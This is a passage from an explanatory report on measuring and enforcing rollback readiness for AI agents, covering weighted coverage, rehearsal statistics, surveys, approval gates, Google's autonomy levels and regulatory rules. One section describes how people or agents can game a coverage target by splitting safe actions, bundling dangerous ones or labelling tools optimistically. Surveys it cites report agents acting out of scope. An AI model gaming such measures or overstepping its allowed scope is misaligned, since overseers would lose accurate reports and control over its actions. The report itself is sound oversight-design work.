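| Settings, code and text | 270 | Yes | £20 | £5,400 |
| E-mails to customers | 27 | No | £10 | £270 |
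| Permanent deletions of customer records | 3 | No | £50,000 | £150,000 |

The weighted coverage is 5,400 / 155,670, or about 3%, although the shop has declared a rollback method for 90% of its changes. Three deletions account for nearly all the difference.

Suppose the shop starts hiding deleted records for 30 days before erasing them, so that it can reverse all three deletions. Plain coverage rises only from 90% to 91%, while weighted coverage rises from 3% to 99.8%. A team that tracked only plain coverage would have little reason to make this change, even though it is the most valuable improvement available.

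This method's weakness is that it relies on guesses about harm. If the shop estimates the harm from each deletion at £500 instead of £50,000, weighted coverage before the improvement is 75% instead of 3%. The team should therefore publish its estimates with the result and list the uncovered actions that could do the most damage. Permanent deletions belong at the top of that list, even without an exact estimate of their harm.

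Harm that occurs before a rollback needs a separate estimate. If a shop charges a customer's card twice and the customer misses a rent payment as a result, a later refund does not undo the missed payment.

### What to report alongside coverage

Coverage describes whether a way back exists but leaves out how well it works. Four other measures fill most of that gap.

| Measure | How to calculate it | A common way to get it wrong |
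|---|---|---|
| Rollback success rate | Successful rollbacks divided by all changes that needed one | Leaving out changes that nobody tried to reverse |
| Time to restore | Time from the start of the harm until normal service returns | Starting the clock when an engineer logs in |
| Data lost | Later orders, edits and other work that the rollback removed | Checking only that the old state has returned |
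| Age of the last rehearsal | Days since the team last carried out this kind of rollback | Ignoring changes to the system since then |

A rollback should count as a success only if it preserves later work. A measure that compares only the old and restored states would count a rollback as a success even if it erased a colleague's later edit. A rollback that the executor declines because of a later edit should have its own category, since the mistake remains but no work is lost. The success rate also depends on which rollbacks the system attempts, which is a reason for caution about GuardedAct's 90%.

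An average time to restore can hide the cases that matter. If nine rollbacks take a minute each and a tenth takes five hours, the average is about 31 minutes, which is far from any of the actual times. A team should report the median and the longest time.

Database engineers set limits for two of these measures. A recovery time objective is the longest acceptable time to restore service, and a recovery point objective is the largest acceptable loss of recent data, usually stated as a length of time. *Always-On Agents* recommends both for AI agents. It proposes tests that corrupt an agent's stored state, interrupt its writes or retry an action after its permission has lapsed. The tests then measure the success rate, the data lost and the cost of recovery against such limits.

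The age of the last rehearsal is easy to record but doesn't show whether the system has changed since. A rehearsal from 90 days ago may still be good evidence if nothing has changed. If the shop has moved its database to another provider, even last week's rehearsal may be worthless. The team can therefore mark a rehearsal as expired whenever the parts of the system it covered change.

### What sixty successful rehearsals establish

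If the shop has rehearsed a rollback 60 times without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 5%. If each rehearsal fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of 60 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. When *p* is 4.9%, that chance is 5%, so at 95% confidence the 60 successes rule out only failure rates above 4.9%. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of rehearsals.

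| Failure rate to rule out at 95% confidence | Rehearsals needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One failure in 60 rehearsals raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 4.9% to 7.7%. At one rehearsal a month, the shop would need almost five years to rule out a 5% failure rate, and its software would have changed many times by then. A program that rehearses the rollback every night could run as many rehearsals in two months.

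The calculation applies only to the conditions that the team rehearsed. If the 60 rehearsals cover six kinds of rollback ten times each, the upper limit for any one kind is 26%. Sixty successful attempts to restore a timeout are not evidence that the team can restore a database. Repeating one rehearsal with the same snapshot, login and amount of traffic adds less evidence than the formula assumes, because a fault that appears only under heavy traffic will never show up in rehearsals with light traffic. The team can learn more from fewer rehearsals if it varies the time of day, the load and the person or agent in charge.

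### What organisations and researchers publish

Few organisations publish the share of their agents' actions that they could reverse. Most available figures come from surveys, which count organisations instead of actions and rely on what executives say about their own companies.

The most detailed comes from the consultancy EY, which worked with Oxford Economics to survey 1,754 senior leaders at organisations that use AI agents. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) presents the results in terms of an "agentic chain of control". As EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) explains, this means monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of an organisation's agents. A Japanese report, GameBusiness.jp's *AIエージェントの問題やニアミス、99％の組織が経験* (2026), gives the share that remains after each condition:

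| Condition, in addition to those above it | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Constantly monitors most or all agents and can export a log of their actions | 26% |
| Can detect a runaway agent before it does financial or operational harm | 11% |
| Has a set procedure for stopping and rolling back a wrong action | 6% |

The 6%, or 105 organisations, excludes those that have a rollback procedure but lack good monitoring, so the share with a procedure may be higher. It also measures only the declared level, since an organisation may never have rehearsed its procedure. Of the 1,204 organisations that reported a wrong action by an agent, 37% said that at least one such action had taken effect and needed correcting.

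Organisations with all three controls had problems just as often as the others but were more likely to have stopped every wrong action before it took effect (77% against 62%). EY cautions that this is a correlation. The answers may also depend on the respondent's role, since only 46% of chief executives said their organisation could stop an agent immediately, compared with 67% of other top executives.

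Many organisations could not calculate coverage. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports on an Enterprise Management Associates survey of 202 technology and security leaders, prepared for Cequence Security. About 46% said they could not easily produce a complete record of what a particular agent had done over the previous 30 days, and 47% had no reliable list of their agents. Without these records, an organisation doesn't know how many actions to include in the denominator.

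Campus Technology's *Enterprises Say They Are Ready for Agentic AI Failures* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 300 IT decision-makers by the backup company Keepit. In the survey, 94% were confident that their recovery plans covered AI agents, but only 32% tested those plans monthly. Some of the others may test less often, such as every quarter. Keepit has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they are unprepared.

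Some figures that mention rollback measure something other than rollback coverage. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports that 74% of leaders in a survey for the company Sinch had shut down or rolled back a customer-service agent. These companies withdrew the agent itself, and the figure doesn't show whether they could undo anything it had already told or promised customers.

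The research literature has a similar gap. *Always-On Agents* examined 435 works and found a rollback mechanism in 27, about 6%. None of the 27 reports how often recovery succeeds after corruption, how much state it loses or what resources it requires. The count of 27 is approximate, because two people who independently labelled a sample of the works agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as having rollback. The count describes what researchers have built and studied, so it can't be used to estimate coverage in working systems.

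### How a coverage target can be gamed

Once managers set a target for coverage, people and agents can reach it without making anything easier to reverse. The simplest method is to split safe actions into smaller ones. The shop's agent has a declared rollback for 270 of its 300 changes. Suppose 100 of those covered changes each edit ten fields, and the agent splits them into single-field changes. Those 100 changes become 1,000, and coverage rises from 90% to 97.5% (1,170 of 1,200), although the same 30 changes remain irreversible.

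Combining dangerous actions into one call also inflates coverage. If the agent sends one message to a list of 5,000 customers, the log shows one uncovered action, whereas 5,000 separate e-mails would count as 5,000 and sharply lower the week's coverage. This can happen unintentionally, because a tool update may change how calls are grouped. Counting completed tasks or affected customers instead of calls makes the measure harder to distort. The team should also report the number of uncovered actions, since splitting safe actions can't reduce it.

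Optimistic labels are harder to spot. Relabelling the 39 hard-to-recover tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry as compensable would raise coverage among the tools that change something from 24% to 43%, without any change to the tools themselves. Honest reviewers can also disagree this much about labels. Sufi reviewed the 49 tools labelled restorable or compensable and moved 26 of them up to a class that counts as uncovered. If those were the only corrections, coverage would fall from 24% to about 11%. Sufi also moved a few tools from other classes into the compensable one, so 11% is not a corrected estimate for the whole registry.

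Software defaults can inflate coverage figures, just as an optimistic reviewer can. A figure based on RAC's rule for calls without a compensating tool would leave sent e-mails out of the denominator because nobody can undo them. An unknown action should count as uncovered until somebody shows otherwise.

The shop can check its labels by testing a random sample. Suppose it picks 50 of the 270 changes with a declared rollback method, reproduces them on a copy of the system, and tries to reverse them. If 40 rollbacks work, the estimated coverage is 80% of the declared 90%, or 72%, with a 95% interval from about 60% to 81%. Someone with no stake in the coverage target should choose the sample, since a team that picks its own will tend to pick rollbacks it knows will work. Rehearsals are open to the same bias, since 60 easy successes can make a report look better than ten difficult attempts.

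Coverage also rises when a gate sends irreversible actions to a person, because the measure counts only autonomous actions. If people take over all 30 uncovered changes, the agent's coverage becomes 270 out of 270. This may be what the shop wants, but the shop still sends the e-mails and deletes the records, and the person who approves these actions can't undo them either. A report of 100% coverage should also give the number of irreversible actions that people approved.

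## How rollback readiness decides what an agent may do alone

A gate needs a rule for deciding what an agent may do, based on what the team knows about the rollback. Under the usual rule, an agent may make a reversible change alone if the team has tested the rollback, and must ask for approval if the rollback is uncertain. If the change is irreversible, a named person decides whether to make it, or the organisation forbids the agent from making it.

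The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote, recommends sorting an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The people who design or operate the system decide which actions need approval, and the agent has no part in that decision. For the online shop, the rule might look like this:

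| Proposed action | What the team knows about the way back | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the lookup timeout from 3 seconds to 8 | The executor has saved the old value, and last night's rehearsal restored it | Agent acts alone |
| Stop writing to the `delivery_note` column | The original code will miss new notes afterwards | A person approves |
| Erase a customer's records permanently | No way back exists | A named person decides |
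| Delete the database backups | No way back exists, and other rollbacks need the backups | Forbidden |

The measurements of rollback coverage show how many changes people would still have to decide on. In the shop's example week, the team had rehearsed the rollback for 150 of the agent's 300 changes. The agent could make those alone, which would leave 150 for people. The team could reduce that number without lowering the standard. Rehearsing rollbacks for the 90 remaining changes that had passed the check would bring it down to 60. Keeping saved copies until the end of the bake time, and rehearsing those rollbacks too, would bring it down to 40.

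An agent should lose this permission when a rollback fails or the supporting rehearsal expires, and regain it only after a new rehearsal succeeds. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly advises organisations to extend an agent's autonomy in stages and withdraw it after failures.

Naming the person who must accept a change's risk is harder than adding an approval button. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* separates the ability to carry out a change from the authority to accept its remaining risk. In its example, an order system uses the status "cancelled" both for orders that customers cancelled and for orders that expired unpaid. Agents can quickly add a separate "expired" status throughout the code. But a payment may arrive after an order has expired, and old records may not show whether the customer cancelled or the order expired. The people responsible for orders and for payments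 may both have to accept that risk. Counting approvals doesn't show whether they have, because several reviewers may all answer to one manager who can overrule them.

### Google's autonomy levels

Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels of autonomy for agents that respond to incidents at Google. Software monitors production at every level, and the levels differ in who does the remaining work.

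| Level | Investigates | Approves the repair | Carries it out | Directs a response with several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Agent | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial autonomy | Agent | Person | Agent | Person |
| L3, high autonomy | Agent | Agent, in specified situations | Agent | Person |
| L4, full autonomy | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

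Google's incident agent, AI Operator, works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. To move up from L2, an agent has to show a sustained success rate on past incidents for which human experts have verified the right repair. It gets no credit for proposing a "rollback" unless it also names the exact program and version.

These tests measure whether the agent chooses the right repair, but not whether anyone could reverse a wrong one. Rollback appears explicitly only in the definition of L4. At L2 and L3, people would presumably have to reverse harmful actions, so they need the saved state and permissions to do so.

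### Actus, the program between the agent and production

Actus is the control program that receives AI Operator's plans. Suppose the agent wants to drain a cell, which is one group of servers.

1. The agent chooses the draining tool from a list that Actus has filtered. Actus fills in the details and produces an exact plan.
2. Actus does its dry run and its checks for an open incident and conflicting actions. Google's safety rules also require a check that enough capacity remains, and they limit how many such actions can run.
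3. Actus considers the risk at that moment. Google's risk assessment takes account of deployments in progress, other incidents, the time of day and the error budget, the amount of failure a service may still have in the current period. Draining a cell may be low-risk on a quiet night and high-risk when traffic in the region is at its peak.
4. If the risk is high or production is behaving unusually, Actus lowers an L3 request to L2 and asks an engineer for approval.
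5. After the action, Actus keeps checking the infrastructure to see whether it worked.

Engineers also have a "Red Button" that lets them pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission from every agent at once.

Most of these protections concern risk in general.

| Protection | What it does | Bearing on rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Predicts the result and the blast radius | None, unless the executor also dry-runs the undo |
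| Open-incident check | Confirms that there is a reason to act | None |
| Concurrent-action check | Finds conflicting repairs | Some, because an undo is then less likely to overwrite another repair |
| Capacity check and rate limits | Prevent overload | None |
| Drop from L3 to L2 | Brings in a person when risk rises | None, unless that person checks the way back |
| Monitoring afterwards | Shows whether the action worked | Some, because it can show that a rollback is necessary |
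| Red Button | Stops further agent actions | None, because completed actions stay in place |

Google may not need a separate check on whether an action can be undone while its agents take actions such as draining traffic and adding capacity, since engineers can usually restore the traffic or remove the extra servers. If another organisation copied all seven protections but gave its agent a tool that deletes databases, it could still lose a database, because the deletion could pass its dry run, belong to an open incident and conflict with nothing.

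An emergency stop can create a need for rollback. If engineers pause a deployment halfway, half the servers may be running the old version and half the new one. The team must then be able to finish or reverse the change, so a block on new agent actions should either exempt rollbacks or still let engineers run them by hand.

### Sentinel-RL and the reversal script

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a system for responding to attackers already inside a company's network, in which reversibility has a more explicit role. The system has three tiers of action. The agent gathers information on its own. It may also take reversible measures, such as quarantining an inbox, without a person's approval once a second agent has checked the reasoning. Irreversible measures need a person's approval.

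The agent must also write a reversal script for every action it proposes. The system attaches the script to the incident ticket, where an analyst can run it with one click. Before an action runs, the system simulates it on a copy of the network to check for wider damage, such as cutting off the only DNS server. An emergency switch returns the whole system to simple rule-based logging in under a minute.

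The paper also says every infrastructure change needs a person's approval, which contradicts its rule for reversible measures. It classes disconnecting a machine as irreversible, although someone can reconnect it, and ending a user's live session as reversible, although the user may lose unsaved work. The tiers therefore seem to reflect how serious an action is as well as whether anyone can undo it. The claim about "every action" is also too broad, because no script can restore wiped data unless the system has copied it first.

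The experiments didn't test the reversal scripts. The trained part of the system chose between four kinds of query and a final verdict, none of which changes the network. It identified simulated attacks with a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.87, and the analyst received a recommendation with an explanation in a median of 6.3 seconds. At that precision, about nine in 100 alarms would be false. The lack of testing is a serious gap because analysts would need the reversal scripts regularly if each alarm led to a quarantined inbox.

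### Rollback as one of six interventions

A gate can do more than allow or block an action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes six interventions, shown here with examples from the shop.

| Intervention | Example |
|---|---|
| Pause | The agent waits while the gate rechecks its permissions |
| Escalate | The agent waits for a person's decision |
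| Narrow | The agent may edit one order instead of all orders |
| Modify | The gate changes a proposed timeout of 80 seconds to 8 |
| Defer | The agent waits until a backup has finished |
| Roll back | The system returns to a saved checkpoint and compensates for completed actions |

The first five can act before a tool call takes effect. After that, the system can only reverse the call or compensate for it, which requires a checkpoint from before the call. Tallam considers rollback the most demanding of the six and the one current software is least ready for. Checkpoints take more time and storage as the agent's working context grows, and compensating for one agent's actions may interfere with another's.

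Tallam's main contribution to readiness is a rule that authorises both an action and its compensation, which the agent may use if the conditions for the action later stop holding. This would help an agent that can revoke a colleague's access but otherwise has no right to restore it. An action with no compensation needs explicit authorisation. Permission to compensate doesn't guarantee that the compensation will work. Tallam built the core of the decision-making program and measured it at a few microseconds per decision, but has not yet tested the full system on a live agent benchmark.

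### Rolling back the agent itself

An agent's instructions can cause a run of bad changes. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* advises teams to keep every version of an agent's prompts, tool permissions, decision limits and thresholds for asking a person. The team marks one version as known to be good and returns to it if the agent misbehaves. The most recent version is a poor default because it may have been live for only an hour.

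AWS recommends starting a new version on 5–10% of traffic, automating the rollback so that it takes less than five minutes, and rehearsing it every quarter. Quarterly rehearsals can catch a procedure that has gone out of date, but collecting the 59 successes needed to rule out a 5% failure rate would take almost 15 years.

Restoring an old prompt changes what the agent does next but doesn't undo its past actions. If a faulty prompt led the shop's agent to cancel 200 orders, the team would still have to reinstate them. Restoring old permissions can also reopen a security hole. If the shop removed the agent's right to delete storage volumes last month, and the known-good version dates from the month before, a full rollback would give that right back. The team should therefore update the known-good version whenever it tightens permissions.

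### Rules that already require a way back

Change-control rules required organisations to prepare for failed changes before AI agents began making changes. These rules include the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), for organisations that handle card payments; the European Union's technical standards under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, for financial firms; and FedRAMP's *Configuration Management*, which applies NIST's security controls to cloud services that the US government uses.

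| Rule | Exact wording | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Payment cards, requirement 6.5.1 | "Procedures to address failures and return to a secure state" | A written procedure |
| EU financial firms, Article 17 | "procedures and responsibilities for aborting changes or recovering from changes not successfully implemented" | An identified procedure and people responsible for it |
| NIST control CM-2(3) | "previous versions of baseline configurations of the system to support rollback" | Saved configurations, in a number the organisation chooses |

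None of these clauses requires anyone to test the rollback. Payment card assessors read the procedures and compare recent changes with their records, so a procedure that nobody has ever run could pass. The words "secure state" do add a condition on what the rollback restores. Reinstalling the shop's release 199 would correct the discounts but let strangers read other people's orders again, and that state would be hard to describe as secure.

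The European Union's standards require tests of business continuity plans. For all but the smallest firms, these tests include switching to backups, and they must check whether normal service can resume. Central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, must be able to recover critical functions within two hours. Continuity tests are good evidence that a firm can recover from a disaster, but they don't show that it can reverse a specific database change.

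The same rules limit who may approve a change. Article 17 requires the people or departments that approve changes to be independent of those that request and make them. The payment-card standard requires documented approval by authorised parties, and the NIST control in CSF Tools' *CM-3* requires a review that considers security and privacy. An agent that approves its own plan would fit poorly with these requirements, and a gate that a separate team controls might fit better. The clauses were not written with agents in mind, so a firm would need to settle this with its assessor or regulator.

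Official guidance from 2026 deals with agents directly and is more cautious than Google's practice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and putting reversibility ahead of efficiency. They want a person to approve system resets and the deletion of critical records, and to review any request to delete logs. They also ask organisations to test recovery from a compromised agent, but set no test for reversing an individual change. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, for Australian government bodies, calls for emergency stops and rollback to the last known safe state.

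### When approval becomes routine

People who receive too many requests may stop reading them, and the gate in Waghmare and Sufi's replay would have made about 1.6 per run. To avoid the same problem in code review, Papapanagiotou and colleagues want engineers to review designs and policies instead of every line of code.

For production changes, a person could approve a kind of action once, together with its limits and its rehearsed rollback. The agent would then ask only about exceptions. This reduces requests only if many of the agent's changes are reversible, and sorting actions by reversibility did not reduce the number of requests in the replay. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and adding people for high-stakes ones. But agents built on the same model may miss the same problems, so three approvals from them may provide little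 more assurance than one.

A request should also give the reviewer the information needed to judge it. For the shop, this could include the old value, the undo procedure, the date it was last rehearsed, the time after which it will no longer work, and anything it won't restore. The shop can check whether reviewers still pay attention by occasionally submitting harmless test requests with obvious faults and counting how many they reject.

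### When a repair can't wait

Waiting for approval prolongs an outage, and in the GuardedAct experiments recovery fell as more repairs went to people. Asking first is worthwhile only if the reviewer would prevent enough harm to justify the delay. Suppose an outage costs the shop £200 a minute and an engineer takes ten minutes to respond, so waiting costs £2,000. The proposed repair has a 5% chance of destroying data worth £100,000, an expected loss of £5,000. The engineer would then have to stop at least 40% of the destructive repairs to justify the wait, which a tired reviewer might not do.

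If the team could reverse the repair, and a mistake would cost only £4,000 before the rollback finished, the expected loss would be £200 and the agent should act at once. Preparing rollbacks for common emergency repairs is therefore a better way to allow fast action than weakening the gate during an incident.

The European Union's standards allow firms to approve emergency changes after making them, provided that their emergency procedures have adequate safeguards. Later approval works well for a reversible repair because a reviewer who disagrees can still have it undone, but if the repair is irreversible, the reviewer can only establish who was responsible. Another compromise is a timed reversal, like those on network devices, which undoes the repair unless an engineer confirms it before the time runs out. However, this also undoes a good repair if nobody responds.

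Blocking an action can also be unsafe. If Sentinel-RL waits for permission to disconnect a machine, an attacker can keep using it. The organization should decide in advance what happens when nobody responds, and keep a second person on call for irreversible actions that may be urgent.

### When a reversible action does serious harm

Reversibility alone is too weak a condition for autonomy, as Google's example of draining a cell at peak traffic shows. The policy also needs a limit on the harm that can occur before the rollback finishes:

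harm before rollback = harm per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to undo)

Suppose a shop takes 2,000 orders a day worth £40 each, or about £56 a minute. A bad setting stops all orders, and the shop needs eight minutes to detect the fault and two to undo it. It loses about £560 in orders at an average time of day, or about £2,200 in the evening if sales are four times as high. If the agent first exposes the change to 5% of customers, known as a canary, the evening loss falls to about £110. With a loss limit of £1,000, the agent could change the setting for everyone at an average time but would have to use a canary in the evening.

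Some changes can do permanent harm within seconds, even if they are easy to roll back. The gate should treat making a customer database public as irreversible, because the agent can restore the setting but nobody can recall copies that strangers have downloaded.
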